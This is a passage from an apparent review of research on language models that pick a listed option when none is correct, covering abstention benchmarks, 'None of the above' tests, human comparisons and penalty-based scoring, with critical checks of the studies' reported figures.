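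In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found a similar effect on short factual questions without options. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, using a prompt that told them to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right. On average, they abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. That is too much for most of these models, which were right on 35% to 61% of the questions when they had to answer. Because the added line was about format, the increase looks more like compliance than a considered view of what they knew.

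Overconfidence could still be a second cause. Moon also compared the models before and after preference training, on 500 ordinary multiple-choice questions. The gap between their confidence in the chosen option and their accuracy grew in all four model families, by 9.3 points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. A model that has become more confident in all its choices might well be less likely to reject a list of plausible options, but Moon did not test lists with the right answer removed.

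### Rewording and step-by-step reasoning

The exact wording of the order matters a great deal. Góral and colleagues tried six versions, including "Pick A or B as the only answer", on the two-digit sums. The reflective judgment scores were:

| Model | Original wording | Average of six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B (base) | 98% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 42.5% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.07% | 14.9% |
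| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 0.8% |

The ranking stays the same, but Llama's score nearly doubles and almost matches Qwen's. Results from a single prompt can therefore be quite misleading about how far apart two models are.

GPT-4o mini's figures are also hard to reconcile. It scores 58% without a hint in the paper's main results, but in another count it rejects 162 of 1,530 lists, or 10.6%. Llama 3.1 70B scores 60% in the main results and 16.1% in the other count. Differences in the difficulty of the sums might account for some of the gap, but the paper does not explain it. The argument depends mostly on the scores near 0% or 100%, and the scores in between are less reliable.

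Góral and colleagues report that scores improved by more than 85% when they asked models to think step by step before answering. But their sample replies show that a model can still over-select even when it has worked out the right answer. Claude 3 Haiku correctly calculates that 59 + 63 is 122, then concludes, "Therefore, the answer is B. 123".

GPT-4o mini also gets 122, writes that it is not an option and that it will check the options again. Llama 3.1 405B writes that the correct answer is not listed but that it needs to choose. Both replies break off mid-sentence, probably because the researchers capped replies at 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With a higher limit, either model might have gone on to pick a wrong option, so the reported improvement may be too large.

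### Fifty people and three trick questions

People also follow bad instructions. Góral and colleagues recruited 50 people through social media and gave them a quiz of 30 sums, three of which had no correct option. The instructions said to choose A or B, but participants typed their replies into a text box, so they could object or write the correct answer. They averaged 26.5 out of 27 on the ordinary sums.

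The results for the three trick questions are inconsistent. The paper reports that the 50 participants caught 2.02 of the three on average, which would be 101 catches in total. But it also reports that 14 people caught none and 15 missed exactly one, so those 29 people made 30 catches. Even if the other 21 caught all three, the total would be only 93, for an average of 1.86.

The paper also says that over 80% of participants "struggled" with the trick questions. It reports that eight of the 50 got the entire quiz right, so the other 42 (84%) made at least one mistake, but some of those mistakes could have been on ordinary sums. The other counts imply that between 58% and 84% of participants missed at least one trick question, and that participants caught between 1.34 and 1.86 trick questions on average.

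So people probably rejected between 45% and 62% of the trick questions, far more than GPT-4o but well short of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a warning. The comparison is loose because a person who spots one trick question can watch for others, while the models answered each question independently.

Góral and colleagues suspect that models may pick up the human habit from the people who rate their replies. They sampled 50 maths conversations from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which raters picked the better of two replies, and found that over 40% of the preferred replies were wrong. One example asks for z if 23z + 3 = 10. The answer is about 0.3, but the preferred reply gives 0.7 and the other gives 2.6, so the rater also had no correct option to choose.

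The evidence for this idea is thin. Raters could have preferred a wrong reply just because they did not check the maths, and the study did not train a model on such data to test the effect. The researchers note that the raters for Llama 3.1 could write their own answer when they disliked both replies, which might explain why the 405B model did well. But the 8B model from the same family scored 0% on the sums in all three versions.

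### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Step-by-step prompting seemed to help on the sums, but *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 benchmark from Kirichenko and colleagues, found that models trained to reason at length before answering were worse at declining unanswerable questions. Most of the benchmark's questions are open-ended, and none is a list of options with the right one missing. The unanswerable ones have a false premise, no known answer or a missing piece of information. For example, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, without giving the dog's weight.

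Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the non-reasoning models they were based on. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and the other was s1.1, which is based on Qwen2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in maths and science, where s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly than the original model did.

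Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention either stayed flat or got worse, depending on the dataset. The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but not in its final answer. In other cases it made up the missing information. Reasoning helps with sums but not here, perhaps because working out 59 + 63 gives a number that isn't on the list, while more reasoning can't supply a missing fact such as the dog's weight.

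Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one model family, Tülu 3, after each stage of post-training. Instruction tuning and DPO increased abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, the reverse of what happened to the Qwen models on sums. But on questions with missing context, abstention dropped sharply after instruction tuning. The final stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention. The early gains may be partly an artefact, because Tülu's training data included examples from one of the benchmark's sources.

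Model size made almost no difference in *AbstentionBench*, unlike in the tests with sums. But the Llama models there were not told to answer A or B, so the two results don't directly conflict.

The models in *AbstentionBench*, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are as outdated as those in the tests with sums, but later work has found the same problem with reasoning in newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The prompt told the models that information might be missing and that they should abstain if so, but reasoning training still made them more inclined to answer. In the unanswerable cases, the models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning,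 then kept reasoning.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also analysed answers from 83 people, who abstained more reliably than any of the reasoning models and spent no longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. These people had an easier task than the 50 who took the quiz, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and could click "Not definitively answerable".

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with instructions for robots, such as fetching a rubber duck that is not in the photograph. Within the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort led to less abstention, and model size had little effect. A prompt that explained when to abstain raised GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate from 15.4% to 88.3%. But every instruction in this benchmark calls for abstention, so it doesn't measure how often the same prompt would make the model refuse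 reasonable requests.

Reinforcement learning can make models better at abstaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues improved abstention by rewarding models for recognising missing information, and *Abstain-R1* (2026) also reports gains from rewarding abstention. So when reinforcement learning makes models worse at abstaining, the cause is probably that it rewards only correct answers.

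## "None of the above" as the correct exam answer

In the tests by Góral and colleagues, a model could reject both answers only by disobeying its instructions. Listing "None of the above" as a lettered option removes that conflict, because a model can reject the other answers and still reply with a letter. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on exam questions of this kind. Average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0% when "None of the above" was the right answer.

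The questions came from MMLU and had four options each. In one version, "None of the above" took the place of the correct answer. In another, it took the place of a randomly chosen wrong answer, so the correct one was still on the list. The models reasoned step by step before choosing. Some of their scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Original question | None-option is correct | None-option is wrong |
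|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4 | 59.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.1 | 53.1 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2 | 48.7 | 82.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2 | 20.6 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 31.6 | 71.8 |
| Average of all 28 | 73.8 | 35.0 | 67.4 |

Tam and colleagues describe the drop as 30 to 50%. In percentage points, 20 of the 28 models had drops in that range, and the full range was 16 to 60. A tiny version of DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest drop, but it scored 25.0% on the original questions, which is no better than guessing, so its score had little room to fall. DeepSeek-V3 did best, but it still missed about a third of the questions whose answer was the none-option.

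When "None of the above" was a wrong option, the models ranked almost the same as on the original questions (a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match), but their average accuracy fell by 6.4 points. A model that never picked "None of the above" would have had one fewer wrong answer to choose from, so its score should have stayed the same or risen. The models must therefore have sometimes picked "None of the above" when the right answer was listed.

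The wording of the none-option also affects accuracy. Tam and colleagues tested four wordings on three models, and "Answer not found" produced the lowest accuracy with all three. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters picked it 13.4% of the time when it was correct, compared with 32.3% for "None of the above". GPT-4o mini scored between 37.6% and 49.4% across the four wordings, so even with the best one it was about 40 points below its score on the original questions.

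### People also score lower

Exam writers have argued about none-options for decades, and Tam and colleagues review some of the research. In an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues (2014), students' average score fell by about a third, from 0.614 to 0.418, when the none-option was correct. The fall was about half for the 28 models, though the students and the models took different tests.

Eyewitnesses make a similar mistake. When the culprit is missing from a police line-up, witnesses often pick someone anyway, as Wells described in 1993.

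One objection to none-options is that a student can get them right without knowing the answer. Suppose a question asks for the length of an astronomical unit, and the correct answer, 150 million km, is missing from the list. A student who wrongly believes it is 100 million km, which is also missing, will choose "None of the above" and get full marks.

Including "none of the above" as an option doesn't necessarily make a test worse. Rich and Johanson (1990) measured how consistently exam questions ranked students, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Questions with the option scored 0.865, and those without it scored 0.828. Tam and colleagues found that questions whose correct answer was "none of the above" separated strong language models from weak ones better than the original questions did.

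### Questions that do not convert

One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn animal that already has the basic structure of its kind. The options are a zygote, a blastocyst, an embryo and a fetus, and the correct answer is a fetus. If "None of the above" replaces "a fetus", a model that picks "an embryo" has not clearly made a mistake, because an embryo is the stage just before a fetus.

Tam and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose options form a sequence and questions that have no single exact answer. On average, about 60% of the questions in a subject remained, with 73% remaining in science and mathematics and 50% in the social sciences.

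GPT-4o did most of this sorting, and people agreed with it on 72.4% of a sample of 200 questions. The reported Cohen's kappa is 0.82. Kappa measures agreement after discounting matches due to chance, so it can't exceed the raw agreement, and one of the two figures must be wrong. If the 72.4% is right, some of the converted questions probably still have a defensible answer. That would make the models look worse than they are, especially in subjects where answers are a matter of degree.

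### Medical exams

Medicine has many such questions, since doctors often have to choose the best of several acceptable treatments. For *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a standard test of medical knowledge, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked every question, and they kept only the 68 for which the clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer.

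All six models did worse on the changed questions. The article's text and table agree on the drop for three of the models but not for the other three:

| Model | Right on the original 68 | Right on the changed 68 | Drop (table) | Drop (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 | 25 |
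| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 26 | 26 |

The table lists the models by size of drop, so the researchers may have sorted the rows without moving the labels. The confidence intervals also look wrong, because all 12 limits are multiples of 1/74, not 1/68. Scimex's press account, *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, incorrectly gives the drops as the total number of wrong answers, with six for DeepSeek and 26 for Llama. The actual totals on the changed questions were 11 for DeepSeek and 39 for Llama.

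Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. That seems too strong. The original question requires choosing the best of four answers, while the changed one also requires judging whether the best of the remaining three is good enough. A doctor could be good at the first task and worse at the second without relying on memorised patterns. Still, the two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy, whereas *AbstentionBench* found the opposite pattern for questions with missing information.

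*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more than 3,000 medical questions, each in seven formats. For example, one format moved the correct answer to position D, and another removed the options. Replacing the correct answer with "None of the provided options" lowered scores the most for models of every size. GPT-5-mini scored 64.1% on that format, GPT-OSS-120B 63.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 55.2%, though all three scored above 80% on every other format.

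But nearly a third of the questions that Bedi and colleagues sampled failed the clinician's check. Cocchieri and colleagues used a different test, removing questions that make no sense without their options, and cut only 14 of the 1,273 MedQA questions. If a third of their converted questions also kept an acceptable answer, a perfect doctor might score only about 68%, and GPT-5-mini's 64.1% could be a much smaller failure than it looks. The researchers also limited how long the models could reason, which may have lowered the scores further.

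### Picking the least wrong option

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) suggest in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* that models compare the options and pick whichever seems least wrong, without deciding whether it is true. This works as long as the right answer is on the list, but it may explain why a model that knows the answer fails to notice when it is missing.

To test the idea, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every possible order of the options, so that luck played little part. They used questions about knowledge and left out those that needed calculation. They then asked the model about each option separately, as a true-or-false question, and also replaced the right answer with "None of the above". The results for MMLU questions, in percent, include:

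| Model | Accepts the right option | Rejects a wrong option | Picks the none-option when it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.1 | 73.0 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6 | 65.9 | 43.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6 | 68.5 | 23.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 90.7 | 58.8 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.2 | 41.7 | 22.6 |

Llama 3 70B had chosen the right answer every time, but it also accepted most of the wrong answers when given each one alone. This fits the explanation well.

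It also fits a slightly different explanation, that models do check each option, but badly. GPT-4o rejected a wrong option 73.0% of the time. If its errors on the three wrong options were independent, it would reject all three 0.73³ = 39% of the time. If its errors always occurred together, it would reject all three 73% of the time. Its actual score of 60.3% lies between the two. The same is true of six of the seven models that Wang and colleagues tested. The exception, GPT-3.5, scored 23.7%, below the minimum of 32% that poor checking would predict.

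Jev is still the clearest case of comparing options without checking them. It could identify the arithmetic answers as wrong when it had to check them, but it rarely chose "None" from the list.

Some of the other evidence from Wang and colleagues is weaker. They took questions that models had got wrong and told the models to select every option that might be correct. The selections included the right answer 79% to 94% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had treated it as plausible all along. But this measures only recall, not precision, so a model that selected all four options would score 100%.

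The none-option scores may also count some of GPT-4o's fair choices as errors. Wang and colleagues report no filter for questions like the one about the embryo, and only about 60% of MMLU questions met the standard that Tam and colleagues set.

*ReMedQA* offers some indirect support for the least-wrong explanation. The large models scored above 80% on a format that told them to select the three incorrect options. A model can do this just by ranking the options and leaving out the best one, and it can answer an ordinary question by ranking too. The same models did worst on the none-option, the only format that requires a model to decide that the top-ranked option is not good enough.

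### Calculated and compared answers

If models go wrong by comparing options, they should do better when they can work out the answer first and then look for it on the list. Tam and colleagues found some evidence of this. When the none-option was correct, accuracy fell by 14.6 points in college mathematics, compared with 46.8 in marketing and 48.1 in business ethics. In their view, a model that has calculated an answer can rule out the wrong options directly, whereas on an ethics question it has to weigh the options against each other.

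The pattern is less consistent across other subjects. The drop in elementary mathematics was 31.1 points, more than twice that in college mathematics, even though the problems are easier. The drop in "global facts", which depends more on recall than on calculation, was only 15.0 points. One possible reason is that scores have less room to drop in subjects where they are already low.

Scores in college mathematics may also be inflated, as a weak student's can be when "None of the above" is correct. A model that makes a mistake in a long calculation will often get a number that isn't among the options, then pick "None of the above" and get the mark. A model confused by a business ethics question can't reach the right answer this way.

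Models also don't simply pick the closest number, as Góral and colleagues found with sums. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) examined questions that reasoning models got right with options but wrong without them. Choosing the option closest to their own answer explained only about 23% of these cases, so "least wrong" must usually mean something other than "nearest in value".

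### Reasoning before seeing the options

Raman and colleagues also varied when models saw the options, using 25 models and 15 sets of questions. In one arrangement, the model saw the options from the start, and in another, it worked out its own answer before seeing them. Answering first should make a missing answer easier to notice, because the model can look for its own answer in the list instead of comparing the options with each other.

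Most of the reasoning models still lost 10 to 20 points when the list of options they saw after their first answer included a none-option. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output picked the none-option on 58% of the questions where it was correct and on 6% of the others. Its false selection rate, as this report defines it, was therefore 42%.

When that model did pick the none-option, it was right 85% of the time. But this figure depends on how often the none-option is correct. By design, it should have been correct on one question in four, though the published scores imply about 38%. At one in four, the same behaviour would make those picks right about 76% of the time.

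The remaining errors have at least two possible causes. The model may have reached a wrong answer that matched one of the distractors, or it may have reached the right answer and chosen a distractor anyway. Raman and colleagues do not separate these causes, and they note that some questions may have no single clear answer.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had models rewrite exam questions so that "None of the above" became the correct answer, then solve their own versions. The scores are adjusted so that 0 means chance and 1 means the model always picked "None of the above". Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. The samples were small, and GPT-5.2's score, with a standard error of 0.16, is indistinguishable from chance.

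These models are much newer than those Tam and colleagues tested, so the problem evidently lasted at least until late 2025. A low score could also mean that the model mistakenly left a correct answer in the question when rewriting it, in which case it may have failed at writing the question but not at solving it.

### Missing knowledge, dislike of the phrase or failure to reject

Photographs of birds and dogs allow a cleaner test than exam questions, because an animal belongs to one species or breed and the others are simply wrong. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, showed models a photograph with several descriptions to choose from. When they replaced the right description with "None of the above", two small open models scored:

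| Model | Birds | Dogs | Dogs, with unrelated wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.2% | 3.8% | about 100% |
| InternVL 2.5-8B | 17.7% | 33.5% | about 100% |

Missing knowledge cannot explain most of this. Qwen chose the right bird 64.9% of the time when the list had four descriptions of similar length. Allowing for lucky guesses, it could recognise about 53% of the birds, but it rejected only 3.2% of the lists that lacked the right answer. Some descriptions without names might loosely fit more than one species, but adding the names removes that ambiguity, and Qwen's score on birds still rose only to 20.0%.

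Models probably miss this answer partly because they are biased against the phrase "None of the above". Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so ignorance alone would not explain why six of the 28 models that Tam and colleagues tested, including Claude 3 Haiku, scored lower. When Cocchieri and colleagues hid the medical questions and showed models only the options, GPT-5-mini picked the none-option for just 3.5% of the MedQA items.

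This reluctance may be a reasonable result of training on ordinary exams, where one of the specific options is usually correct. Only 352 of MMLU's 14,042 questions include a "none of the above" option. Tam and colleagues raised a small Llama model's score from 28.5% to 57.7% by training it on questions with that option.

But the phrase is not the main obstacle. Qwen and InternVL chose it almost every time when the wrong options had nothing to do with dogs. Wang and colleagues also tried a version without the phrase. They replaced the right answer with meaningless text and let the model reply "no answer". With worked examples in both prompts, GPT-4o gave that reply on 59.5% of the MMLU questions but scored 68.6% when "None of the above" was on the list, so removing the phrase did not help.

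The remaining cause is that models fail to reject options that are wrong but plausible, which probably accounts for the largest part of the drop on questions with one clear answer. Models differ in how plausible a wrong option has to be before they choose it. Tam and colleagues asked several models to match each of 500 lines of everyday conversation, none related to banking, to one of 77 banking requests or "other". Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly chose "other" 96.4% of the time and GPT-4o mini 85.2%, compared with 14.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.2% for Gemma 2 27B.

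A model may choose "None of the above" because it is uncertain, not because it has rejected every option. Atabuzzaman and colleagues blurred the photographs and added "None of the above" to lists that still included the right description. InternVL picked "None of the above" 85% to 97% of the time, apparently because it could no longer tell what was in the picture, while Qwen picked it only 5% to 10% of the time. InternVL had no other way to abstain because the lists didn't include an "I don't know" option, and a test without that option would count its uncertainty as a claim that every description was wrong.

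## Penalties for choosing a wrong option

By Chow's rule, a model should always guess when wrong answers carry no penalty, and most language model benchmarks are scored this way. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) argues that this scoring is one reason why models confidently state falsehoods, and that benchmarks should announce a penalty for errors. An earlier version circulated in 2025 as *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

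### How scoring rewards guessing

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Models cannot know everything, because some facts appear once in their training text or not at all.
2. Most influential benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.
3. Under that scoring, a guess earns more on average than an abstention.
4. Developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, designs and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.
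5. Benchmarks should therefore take points off for errors, and the question should state how many.

For base models, Kalai and colleagues back the first premise with a theorem. Suppose someone mixes true statements and random false ones in equal numbers, then sorts them by whether the model gives each a probability above a certain cut-off. The theorem links the errors in this sorting to the errors the model makes when it writes:

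rate of false statements ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching its training text at the cut-off. Both corrections are usually small. For example, each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

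The second premise rests on a review of ten benchmarks from four leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a second model to grade each reply out of ten. Under its grading guide, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, and a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6.

The third premise is Chow's rule with no penalty for errors, but it assumes that a right answer exists. If a list has no correct option, choosing and abstaining both score zero. The scoring therefore gives no incentive to choose when the model assigns every option zero probability of being right, but choosing has the higher expected score if any option's probability is above zero.

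The fourth premise is the hardest to check from outside the companies. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the incentive with results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first.

They also tried a simple safeguard on four stronger models. Each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The scores below run up to 1, and the last two columns are for the models without the safeguard, with one point off for each error:

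| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the safeguard | Score, penalty not stated | Score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would leave it out. With a one-point penalty for errors, it raised every model's score. Kalai and colleagues report that it helps even when the model is told that errors carry no penalty, but then they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

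### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues use the term "open rubric" for a question that comes with its scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, an error loses L points and abstaining earns zero. The threshold in Chow's rule is then t = L / (1 + L), so penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The 2025 version mistakenly pairs 0.75 with a penalty of 2.) Giving t points for abstaining and zero for an error creates the same incentive, and the researchers mainly used this scoring in their prompts.

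Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's JEE entrance exam uses them, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty and that the main benchmarks should have one, because a separate test for false statements does little good if nine other tests reward guessing. They admit that real users rarely state a penalty, so a model might avoid guessing when the prompt states one and still guess in ordinary use.

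All of this is more about models not knowing the answer than about lists that don't contain one. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, but the model may not know it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary on the company's website, does mention questions that nobody can answer, but as a reason why accuracy will never reach 100%.

The difference matters for the proposed reform. With the symbols from the first section, where a right choice earns g and a wrong one costs k, a model's average score per item is

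q(cg − wk) − (1 − q)fk

As with precision, the score doesn't depend on f if every list has a correct option, however large the penalty is. Take two models with c = 0.9 and w = 0.1, as before, and false selection rates of 100% and 20%. If a correct choice earns one point and a wrong choice loses one, both models average 0.8 on the ordinary exam. If half the items have no correct option, they average −0.1 and 0.3. A penalty on ordinary exams could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but measuring over-selection also requires items with no correct option.

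### Removing the answer from problems that models can solve

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, published by Jinhyeok Kim and Hye-Young Jung in October 2026, combines a stated penalty with questions that have no correct option. Kim and Jung took ten-option mathematics problems from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and deleted the correct option. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 point and the reply "ABSTAIN" scored 0. The prompt also included the sentence "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN". No reply could earn the 4 points, but omitting them from the prompt would have revealed that the correct option was missing.

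Here too, a correct option can remain after the labelled one is deleted. One problem asks for the ratio of toucans to parrots in a zoo with 15 toucans and 60 parrots. The labelled answer is 1:04, meaning 1 to 4, but the options also include the equivalent 15:60, so a model that picks 15:60 after 1:04 is deleted is right. Kim and Jung had ChatGPT and Gemini look for such cases, then made the final decisions themselves. They dropped 119 of the 1,237 problems, 72 because another option could be correct and 47 because the label itself looked wrong, which left 1,118.

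This filtering matters most for the best models. It lowered GPT-5's measured rate of false selection from 17.5% of problems to 11.6%, or from about 216 problems to 130. The 119 faulty problems therefore accounted for roughly 40% of GPT-5's apparent errors, compared with about 15% for GPT-4.1-nano, a much weaker model. A benchmark that skips this step will understate the lead of strong models over weak ones.

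To control for ignorance, Kim and Jung gave each model the original problems three times and looked separately at those it got right every time. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Accuracy on the original problems | False selections, all problems | False selections, solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1 | 18.9 | 15.5 |
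| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5 | 16.2 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 | 52.2 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 | 11.0 | 8.6 |

Restricting the test to problems the model solved barely lowers the rates of false selection, so missing knowledge explains little of the behaviour. Accuracy also predicts it poorly. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash score within half a point of each other on the original problems, but Claude makes about twice as many false selections.

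Qwen's low rate excludes about 23% of its replies to the no-answer lists, mostly because it reached the length limit before finishing. If all the excluded replies had ended in a wrong choice, its rate on all problems would have been about 32% instead of 11%. The OpenAI reasoning models and the Gemini models ran on low reasoning settings, so their rates might change with more reasoning.

"Solved" also slightly overstates what the models can do. A model can use the options to get a problem right, for instance by estimating the value and picking the option that matches, and then be unable to tell that the exact value is missing. The GPT-4.1 models also ran at a temperature of zero, which makes a model give nearly the same reply each time, so three right answers from them are little more evidence than one.

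Still, two of GPT-5-mini's replies show that it can work out the correct answer, identify that it is missing from the choices and pick a wrong one anyway. One problem asks for the sum of an infinite series. The model calculates that the sum is about 1.58198, notes that the closest choice is 1.618 and picks it. In the other problem, the model finds the correct value, 3, and writes that it is not among the choices. It then cites a related theorem whose answer is 6 and concludes that "the intended answer must be 6".

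The prompt included instructions for what to do if no choice was correct. The second reply would be more reasonable without them, since a student who finds no right answer on a printed exam may well suspect a misprint and look for the question the examiner meant to ask.

Kim and Jung also tested two models on questions from many subjects. They started with the 400 MMLU questions from Góral and colleagues and dropped 60, including 34 because another option could be right. Some choices counted as wrong in the earlier study may therefore have been reasonable. On the remaining 340 questions, GPT-5-mini made false selections on 42.2% of those it had solved, and Qwen3-8B on 32.7%.

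These rates are far above those for mathematics, but part of the gap may come from the questions. Kim and Jung kept 85% of theirs, while the stricter filter that Tam and colleagues used on MMLU kept about 60%. Kim and Jung's set therefore probably still includes some questions where the second-best option is defensible. Each question also has fewer options, with three left instead of nine.

### Changing the penalty and changing the instruction

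Kim and Jung repeated the mathematics test with penalties of 0.5 and 2. With 4 points for a right answer, Chow's rule gives the thresholds in the second column below. The other columns give the percentage of false selections on solved problems:

| Penalty | Choose if p is above | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 13.1 | 46.8 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 12.8 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
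| 2 | 0.33 | 13.2 | 46.4 | 9.9 |

Quadrupling the penalty made almost no difference. Across the six models in this comparison, no rate moved by more than 1.5 points.

Changing the instruction had a much larger effect. In one version, the prompt gave the scoring rule and told the model to maximise its expected score. In another, it gave the rule and added "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN". The last row is the main version, which mentions that no choice may be correct:

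| Instruction | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 23.5 | 41.1 | 75.7 | 31.2 |
| Abstain if unsure | 21.5 | 48.2 | 65.0 | 32.5 |
| Abstain if no choice is correct | 12.8 | 27.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |

Compared with the scoring rule alone, the sentence about no correct choice removed between a third and 71% of the false selections, depending on the model. Telling models to abstain if unsure did much less, and made GPT-4.1-mini worse. That makes sense if the models were confident in their calculations. A model that is confident in its result of 1.58198 has no reason to abstain under that instruction, and instead needs to be told that the correct answer may not be among the options.

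The experiment can't show that models ignore probabilities, even though the rates are flat. Moving the threshold from 0.11 to 0.33 should change a decision only if the model gives its best option a probability between those two numbers. A model that has solved the zoo problem and found every listed ratio wrong should give each option a probability near zero and abstain at all three penalties. A model that is 60% sure the examiner meant 6 should choose 6 at all three. If the best option's probability is usually near zero or well above a third, a model that followed Chow's rule perfectly would produce the same flat rates.

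The thresholds are also very low. If a model is certain that one of the nine remaining options is right but has no idea which, a blind guess has a one-in-nine chance of being correct and exactly breaks even at a penalty of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would require a penalty of 36. Every run with a changed penalty also kept the sentence about no correct choice, which a model can follow without using the points.

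The effect of that sentence also doesn't prove that models reason about probabilities. The sentence might make a model think a faulty list is more likely, which lowers p, or the model might just be following the instruction. Measuring how often the same prompt makes models reject lists that do contain the right answer would help distinguish these explanations. Kim and Jung didn't offer "ABSTAIN" on the original problems, so their test doesn't measure over-abstention.

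### Penalties of up to 100 points

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a much wider range of penalties. Its test, RiskEval, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and it varies the penalty for a wrong answer up to 100 points. At 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. The model must also state its confidence, so the researchers can check whether its decisions are consistent with that confidence.

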